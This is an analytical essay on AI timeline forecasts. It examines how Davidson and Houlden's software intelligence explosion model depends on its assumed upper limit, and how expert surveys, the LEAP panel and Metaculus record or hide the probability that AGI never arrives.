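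Finnveden explained the two headline figures by changing one input at a time in the online version of the model. If the pace stayed constant, making 3 years of progress in one year would require software to improve 6 times as fast as before, because software supplied only half of past progress. The median speed-up of 8x is a little above that, and *r* is a little more likely than not to start above 1, so the chance of this is somewhat over one half. The limit lowers that chance by only 5 to 10 percentage points, but it matters much more for 10 years of progress.

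| Version of the model | Chance of 10 or more years of progress in one year |
|---|---|
| As published | 18% |
| No upper limit on software | about 60% |
| Limit kept, but *r* stays constant until the run reaches it | 33% |
| *r* starts at 3.6 in every run | about 60% |
| Top of the range raised by 6 OOMs (Davidson's test) | roughly 10 points higher |

With no limit, the chance of 10 years of progress in one year is about the same as the chance that *r* is above 1, which is 58%, and the chance of 100 years is just as high. A hard ceiling lowers the 10-year chance to 33%, and letting *r* decline on the way to the ceiling lowers it to the published 18%. The shape of that decline is a guess, and the paper acknowledges that returns could worsen much sooner or hold up until the last order of magnitude.

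Davidson thinks the model's *r* may decline too slowly. In his example, *r* starts at 4 and the limit is 15 OOMs away. The model keeps *r* above 1 for about 11 of those OOMs, but he sees a good chance that it would drop below 1 after only a few. A faster drop would make 10 years of progress less likely, so correcting the model's errors wouldn't always make the predicted explosion larger.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two other versions. In one, the company had to spend some of its software gains on shortening training runs as progress accelerated, which changed the published probabilities by at most about 2 points. The other began earlier, with AI gradually taking over research during five years of growth in computation. It produced a more dramatic explosion, probably because they also raised *r* and moved the limit 3 OOMs further away to account for the earlier start. Davidson said in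 the comments that the explosion would have been slower with the inputs unchanged.

The chance of acceleration depends on *r*, which is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of computer-vision software doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They raise this to 4, mainly because better software also makes AI more capable, then lower it in stages to 1.2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models, and calls for targeted experiments.

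The last of those reductions, from 1.7 to 1.2, depends on how far software is from its limit. If it is 10 OOMs away and *r* declines steadily to zero, *r* falls by 0.17 per OOM of progress. Davidson and Houlden expect about 3 OOMs of progress by 2030. If the limit were 20 OOMs away, the same calculation would lower *r* only to about 1.45, and the chance that it starts above 1 would rise from 58% to 67%. The simulation draws *r* and the limit independently, so a run with a distant limit is no more likely to have a high *r*.

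### Why more than 16 years is impossible

The simulation never draws a limit above 16 OOMs, so no run can make more than 16 years of progress, however high the speed-up or *r*. Progress slows as a run nears its limit, so no run makes even 16 years of progress within one year. The simulation therefore puts the chance of 20 years of progress in one year at exactly zero, while a model without the limit would put it at about 60%.

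This has the same effect as truncating a wider distribution. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the limit is far beyond 16 OOMs, truncating the range at 16 makes every smaller limit 1.25 times as likely. The forecaster could instead keep the 20% and spread the other 80% evenly between 6 and 16 OOMs. Finnveden's rough rule is that 10 years of progress in one year requires a limit at least 11 OOMs away and an *r* of at least 1.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% under the published ranges. Keeping the 20% chance of a far limit raises this to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, and raises the chance of 20 years of progress in one year from zero to about 8%.

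The hard upper bound therefore changes the published 10-year figure only slightly but determines the forecast for anything much larger. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could be more than 10 times as fast as before but won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. The simulation can't test the claim about 30 times, because its inputs already exclude 30 years of progress. That claim has to rest on the argument that 30 OOMs of efficiency gains are implausible.

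The range also has a hard lower limit, because no run can have fewer than 6 OOMs left. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one OOM. The model can produce an explosion that small only if a low *r* slows progress, because possible improvements can't run out that early. Davidson and Houlden accept that they underestimate the extremes in both directions, since they leave out both radical new methods and the chance that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research.

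### Why not 3 million?

The strongest criticism on LessWrong came from a commenter who thought the model was far more detailed than the knowledge behind its inputs. The commenter asked why "fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm" should be worth 3x to 30x rather than 300x or 3 million. Known physical limits barely restrict the figure. The paper also didn't explain why the gain from better-quality data should stop at 300x. The commenter worried that the simulation and equations would lead readers to assume that evidence had determined the range.

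Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that most of the paper was about estimating its inputs. He agreed that the commenter had found the weakest input. The entry for fundamental improvements covers every gain not listed elsewhere, and he added it after a reviewer pointed out that such gains might exist. To estimate the sizes of the gains, he asked people with relevant expertise to guess and had others review the guesses.

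He then conceded the main point, that the uncertainty about the limit was "way bigger" than in his simulation, and that a much wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions". He didn't consider this a flaw in the model, because if nobody knows how far software can improve, nobody knows how large the explosion would be, and the model shows how the first uncertainty leads to the second. That is a fair defence of the equations, but the published results come from the narrower range, so they imply more certainty than Davidson has, especially by assigning no probability to anything beyond 16 years.

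Another commenter argued that the limit decides almost everything, from slightly better software engineering to a godlike superintelligence, so that any estimate of it was close to circular. The original critic said that the paper contained no evidence at all about the limits that determine the size of the explosion. Davidson disagreed and listed what he thought still counted:

- *r* may already be below 1, in which case the explosion would be short.
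- Ten years of progress would need about 10 OOMs of efficiency gains, which is large by the standards of machine learning and more than many technologies have ever achieved.
- The gap between the AI's training and human learning would have changed the estimate if it had turned out much larger or smaller.
- Readers can check some of the gains beyond the human level, such as the one from giving a brain more data.
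- The remaining gains are guesses, but the people he asked could have found no large improvements beyond the brain, and they found several.

This is better evidence of how far an explosion would probably get than of where software stops improving. A low *r* ends an explosion early wherever the limit is, and the historical comparison is a reason to expect both a low *r* and a near limit. The list of gains beyond the brain supports the bottom of the range better than the top, because finding seven improvements doesn't rule out an eighth or show that none of the seven is enormous. Davidson acknowledged that someone who already believed one factor was massive wouldn't change their mind much.

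Finnveden also weakened the historical comparison. The paper had noted that Epoch AI found a 2-OOM gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, and no examples of much larger gains. But that gain measures how much less computation developers need to reach a fixed level of ability. Nobody could train AGI with the computation GPT-4 uses to process one input, however good the algorithms. The paper's limit concerns how much more ability developers can get from a fixed amount of computation, and Davidson and Houlden themselves expect more room for that kind of progress. Davidson said that he hadn't appreciated this point and that it weakened the argument against a high upper bound.

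Finnveden also doubted that 14 OOMs was so extreme for "arbitrarily powerful technology". He noted that transistor costs fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted the example was cherry-picked. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the 14 OOMs begin at the level of the brain. As a better comparison, he calculated that Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6 OOMs more than the brain achieves. This is only an analogy, since the energy needed for each operation doesn't determine how many operations it takes to learn something.

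This exchange led Davidson to test a higher limit. He raised the top of his range for gains beyond human learning from 10 OOMs to 16, the corrected total of 14 plus 2 for gains he might have underestimated. The chance of 3 years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%. He called 16 reasonable, though it seemed too high to him, and said readers could reasonably raise his probabilities.

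He thought a week of research and interviews with experts could improve the estimate substantially. In the meantime, he added a warning that some of the gains could plausibly exceed his upper estimates and removed a claim that the paper would show "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be. The main results still use 16 OOMs as the maximum.

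## Surveys and forecasting platforms: "never" as an answer

The builder of a timelines model decides where each distribution ends, while survey organisers decide this for all respondents through the questions they write and how they process the replies.

Suppose a researcher in 2026 gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next 100 years. Four common question designs would record that belief differently.

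| What the organisers ask for | The researcher's answer | What happens to the 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability, or "never" | 2038, 2088, "never" | The organisers count the "never" but leave it out of the average dates |
| Probability within 10, 20 and 50 years | 8%, 16%, 40% | A fitted curve turns it into late arrival |
| Probability before 2100, then a date if it happens by then | 59%, then 2063 | It joins the 21% for arrival after 2100 |
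| A curve over dates up to 2100, with an open end | 50% by 2088, 41% beyond the range | It joins the 21% for arrival after 2100 |

### A box marked "never"

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that accepted "never" as an answer. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from two sets of conference participants, a Greek AI association, and a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and 170 replied. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each of three probabilities of HLMI existing, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

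| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 people (16.5%) |

A tick in the bottom row doesn't mean that the respondent thought HLMI was impossible, only that they gave more than 10% to "never". A tick at 50% means more than half, and a tick at 10% means more than 90%. If everyone who ticked the box at one level also ticked it at the higher levels, and everyone else named a year, the 170 respondents divide as follows:

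| Probability the respondent gave to "never" | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | 2 |
| 50% to 90% | 5 |
| 10% to 50% | 21 |
| 10% or less | 142 |

The average probability of never was therefore somewhere between 4% and 18%, a range that includes Cotra's 10%.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they left the "never" answers out of their averages. This must be true of the means, and probably also of the medians in the same tables. If so, 2075 is the median answer of the 142 people who named a year at the 90% level. Counting the other 28 as later than every year would move the median to the 60th percentile of those 142 dates. At the 50% level, the same correction would move the median only to about the 52nd percentile of the dates given, so it would hardly change from 2040.

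"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" concluded that experts expect high-level machine intelligence "with 90% probability" by 2075, although one in six respondents answered "never" for the 90% level. The means also depend on the last year respondents could choose. One person who chose 5000 for the 90% level would have added about 20 years to the mean.

Some answers also contradict each other. Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and about 30 people (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only 7 people ticked "never" at the 50% level, so at least 23 of those 30 either named a year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance or left the answer blank. Some of them presumably misread one of the questions.

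Multiple-choice polls can produce much higher shares of "never". At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth marking 50 years of AI, 50 of 123 participants (41%) said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. On the same day, 21% said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to build a simulation of human thought, and 14% said the same of the brain's architecture. In this kind of poll, each person picks the option that seems most likely. Someone who gives "never" a 30% chance and spreads the rest over several periods might pick "never" or one of the periods, so the share who pick "never" measures how many people lean towards it, not how probable they think it is.

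Twenty years later, the share was much lower. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews, in which four of 103 AI researchers (3.9%) said AGI could not be achieved. Another 22.3% said it already existed. The questions and samples differ too much from those of 2006 to measure a trend, but opinion has probably changed.

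People who would answer "never" may also refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to test for bias. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objected that only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members are trying to build it.

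### A curve that has to reach 100%

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the answers of 352 authors from two leading machine learning conferences to the first survey, in 2016. AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

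Half the respondents give probabilities for fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50, and the other half give the years by which they think the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers by least squares and average these distributions to get the aggregate forecast.

A gamma distribution describes waiting times, with an adjustable shape and scale. Like the log-normal curves suggested on LessWrong, it gives "never" a probability of zero for every respondent, because its cumulative probability approaches 100% whatever the shape and scale.

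The researcher from the start of this section would answer 8%, 16% and 40%. A gamma distribution with shape 1.2 and a scale of 74 years comes within half a percentage point of all three.

| Years from the survey | Researcher's own probability | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 80% | 67% |
| 200 | 80% | 91% |
| 300 | 80% | 97% |

The fit changes the median only slightly, from 2088 to about 2091. After that, the fitted curve is first too low and then too high, and it turns the 20% probability of "never" into a probability of arrival in the distant future.

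A gamma curve would misrepresent a more sceptical respondent's view even more. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 45% chance of ever arriving and answers 10%, 20% and 40%. This person has no median date, but a gamma curve with shape 1 comes within two points of each answer and puts the median 68 years after the survey. The curve reaches 99% within 500 years. Three answers that end at 40% after 50 years aren't enough to tell whether the respondent expects the probability to stop at 45% or continue to 100%, so the organisers would need to ask another question.

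Respondents who type 0% for every year cause a different problem, because any curve that starts late enough fits three zeros perfectly, whether it begins to rise after 100 years or 100,000. Until it rises, the curve lowers the average as a "never" would, but the fitting software, not the respondent, determines when it rises.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers to the 2023 survey, which include many zeros. For the automation of all occupations, the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. At least 15% of respondents gave zero even at 50 years. A gamma curve with shape 2 fits the three medians almost exactly and reaches 50% after about 158 years and 90% after about 366, but these respondents were not asked about any year after the fiftieth.

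The other half of the respondents had to type in a year for 90%, although some may have thought the probability would never get that high. The median answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years. Only a few enormous entries could produce that mean, and they were probably the closest those respondents could get to answering "never".

The form of the question also changes the dates. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median respondent said 30%. When asked how long the chance would take to reach 50%, the median respondent said 20 years. People give later forecasts when they are free to state a low probability.

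Respondents must also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", a condition Müller and Bostrom had used too. This excludes scenarios in which AI never arrives because, for example, a world war ends AI research. A reader who sees a 10% chance of such a disruption before the survey's median date should lower the probability for that date from 50% to 45%. Respondents also have to decide whether a deliberate, worldwide halt to AI research would count as a negative disruption.

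### Refitting the 2023 answers

Adamczewski found that the gamma curves often miss even the answers people gave. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but not always three. When it can't match all three, it tends to fit two well and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent put the probability at 90% within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit thus cut the respondent's 10% chance of later arrival or no arrival to 0.02%.

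The cause is the squared error, which counts a miss of five percentage points the same everywhere, even though going from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of failure by a factor of six and going from 50% to 55% cuts it by only a tenth. Adamczewski recommends either a logarithmic penalty, which weights errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, or flexible curves that pass through all three answers. He prefers the flexible curves, though they change the aggregate only slightly.

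The method of averaging respondents' forecasts matters much more. AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose that 30 of 100 respondents think AGI will never arrive and the other 70 are certain it will arrive by 2100. The mean forecast rises to 70% and stays there, while the median reaches 100% by 2100. A median of probabilities therefore does not reflect a belief in "never" held by fewer than half the respondents.

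| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes from averaging in many people who gave very low probabilities. It is better read as a sign that a large minority doubts this will happen than as a date. Adamczewski uses the median instead and gets 2103, but he has very low confidence that the median is the better choice. He chose it for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability.

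Adamczewski also considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to people with extreme views. It failed because many of the fitted curves have values that a computer can't distinguish from 0 or 1, and a single such value makes the average 0 or 1. Clipping the probabilities first solves this, but the result then depends on the chosen floor and ceiling. The ordinary mean gave roughly the same answer as the geometric mean with everyone's probabilities clipped to between 10% and 90%. Adamczewski thought that much clipping was extreme for a survey that asks respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

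Readers can easily mistake the fitted curves for respondents' actual answers. According to Adamczewski, the middle half of experts gave automation by 2103 a chance of between 25% and 100%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* took this to mean that at least a quarter of AI experts are certain of automation by then, and wondered whether they were really experts. Another assumed that they were overconfident. But the survey did not ask about 2103, as Adamczewski points out, and the 100% comes from extending each person's answers to that year. Some respondents did express certainty in their answers, however, and more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople entered 100% for 50 years ahead.

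### 2047 or 2116

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. HLMI requires machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labour" requires that, for every *occupation*, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110 for full automation of labour.

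An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better than humans could also do every occupation better. The occupation milestone should therefore arrive no later than the task milestone, yet respondents in every survey put it decades later.

| Survey year | Every task, 50% by | All occupations, 50% by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
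| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures are from the fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says the researchers don't know why the gap is so large but think differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Sarma and colleagues use full automation as their example of how much framing affects expert surveys.

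The gap is large compared with other influences on these dates. The forecast for every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, but the change of wording still shifted the date by 56 years in 2024. Changing the sample matters less. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a 50% date of 2058 for its main 2016 sample and 2060 for a new sample in 2019. The 2019 survey also included a panel from the earlier round, and that panel's date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

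Adamczewski found that people quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. He combines the two questions into one forecast with a median of 2073. That prevents selective quotation, but it averages two answers that can't both be right.

For its 2024 sample, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, of whom 2,052 replied, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the authors think researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

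### A probability first, then a date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asked separately whether and when AGI would arrive. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

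AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

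If one person held the experts' median views, the conditional-median rule would turn them into an overall forecast:

| By | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. That is halfway between the percentiles for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts the median at 2057 or 2058. The forecast has no 90% date before 2100.

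However, such a person may not exist. Each published figure is the median of a separate set of answers, and the median of a product isn't generally the product of the medians. In the example below, three panelists' first answers stay the same while their second answers change.

| | Panelist 1 | Panelist 2 | Panelist 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2100 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| By 2050 if so, version A | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
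| By 2050 overall, version A | 25% | 8% | 86% | 25% |
| By 2050 if so, version B | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| By 2050 overall, version B | 5% | 72% | 48% | 48% |

Both versions have the same published medians, 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. But the median panelist's overall probability is 25% in version A and 48% in version B. Multiplying the medians gives the right answer if the panelists who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner, in exactly the same order. That is probably roughly true of AI forecasters, so 40% is a sensible estimate. The institute could calculate the exact figure by multiplying each panelist's own answers before taking the median.

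Because the date is conditional, someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2100 still has to name a year, and that year counts as much towards the median of 2050 as the year named by someone who gives it a 99% chance.

The remaining 20% combines AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and AGI arriving without most of the panel agreeing that it has. The institute has previously confused a forecast of how a panel will vote with a forecast of the event itself. According to *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, an earlier LEAP report presented a figure as the probability of "rapid" AI progress, but the panelists had estimated what percentage of the 2030 panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. The LEAP team then corrected the wording.

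Forecasters can give different answers when asked for the probability of an event than when asked for its date. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the organisers asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by certain years, and separately for the date of "advanced AI" with a 90% confidence interval. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports both sets of answers. Experts as a group gave the first event an 85% chance by 2100. Their interval for the second ran from 2029 to 2097, which implies a 95% chance by 2097 if it leaves 5% at each end. Superforecasters gave the first event about a 75% chance by 2100, and their interval for the second implies a 95% chance by 2120 on the same assumption. The two events are defined differently, which may explain some of the gap. But a date interval can't include "never", so a forecaster who gives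 "never" a 15% chance has to leave it out or choose an extremely late upper limit.

### Beyond the end of a Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website that scores volunteers' forecasts of future events. On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability distribution over a fixed range of dates. Either end of the range can be closed or open.

On a Metaculus question with a closed upper bound, the cumulative curve must reach 100% at that bound, according to a forum discussion titled *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*. A forecaster who expects a later date still has to put that probability somewhere inside the range. The platform doesn't support spikes of probability on a single value, so the forecaster can't put it all on the last date and can only approximate this with a steep rise just before the end.

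If a question's range has an open upper end, the forecaster's curve can stop below 100%, and the remaining probability is assigned to outcomes beyond the range. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site collects only the total for those outcomes, not how it is distributed. If the researcher from the start of this section entered 41% above 2100, the site would have no record that half of it meant "never".

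Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If the event falls inside the range, the score uses the height of the forecaster's curve on that date, scaled so that a flat forecast over the whole range has a height of about 1. If the event falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster put there like a forecast on the yes-or-no question "Will the value be above the upper bound?"

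Suppose three forecasters draw curves of the same shape but put different shares of their probability beyond the range. With nothing beyond the range, the curve would have a height of 2 on the date AGI arrives.

| Share beyond the range | Log score if AGI arrives on that date | Log score if it doesn't arrive in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | −3.00 |
| 20% | 0.47 | −1.61 |
| 40% | 0.18 | −0.92 |

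Leaving out the tail raises a forecaster's score a little if AGI arrives within the range and lowers it a lot if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive within the range would expect an average score of about 0.05 from entering 20%, −0.09 from entering 5% and −0.04 from entering 40%, so the best strategy is to enter what they believe. The score is the same whether AGI arrives a year after the range ends or never, so forecasters have no incentive to consider how to divide the out-of-range probability between late arrival and never.

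Metaculus also limits how extreme a forecast can be. It adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, so no part of the range gets zero probability (Cromwell's rule). On yes-or-no questions, it only accepts answers between 0.1% and 99.9%. If the same limits apply to out-of-range probability, a forecaster who ignores the tail can get a log score no worse than −6.9.

AGI could arrive on any day and settle the question, but nobody can confirm that it missed the range until the range has ended. Metaculus averages scores over the whole life of a question. When a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero, which the site calls "score truncation" (unrelated to truncating a distribution). Without this rule, forecasters could gain by exaggerating the chance of arrival at first and lowering it later. Even with it, the scores for an out-of-range outcome may be decades away, so volunteers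 have little reason to spend time on the tail.

The headline date on a Metaculus question is the median of the Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of all forecasters. It is roughly the date by which the middle forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, and it is not conditional on arrival. A forecaster who puts more than half of their probability beyond the question's range counts as later than every date shown. Müller and Bostrom could have treated their "never" answers the same way.

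The community's out-of-range share is also a median, so it may not reflect the views of a large minority. If 60% of forecasters put 2% beyond the range and the other 40% put 90% there, the median is 2%, although the average is about 37%.

Metaculus's AGI questions have some of the most widely quoted dates in the field. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives the Metaculus forecast of February 2026 as 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". Very little about "never" can be inferred from 25% and 50% dates, because the out-of-range share could still be anything from almost nothing to almost half.

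The scorecard lists the Metaculus median next to "50% by 2040" for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the survey's own report gives 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording, and both dates assume that science continues undisrupted. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is not directly comparable with the Metaculus date either. It leaves out the 20% of probability that the institute's experts put after 2100 or on never, while the Metaculus date includes whatever forecasters put beyond the range. Counting that 20%, the institute's date is about 2057, which is about 25 years from the Metaculus date instead of the 17 or 18 that the headline dates suggest.

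Definitions and self-selection probably explain part of that difference. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the Metaculus definition is too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or produce new scientific insights. It also argues that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. People who expect AGI never to arrive have less reason to forecast its date.
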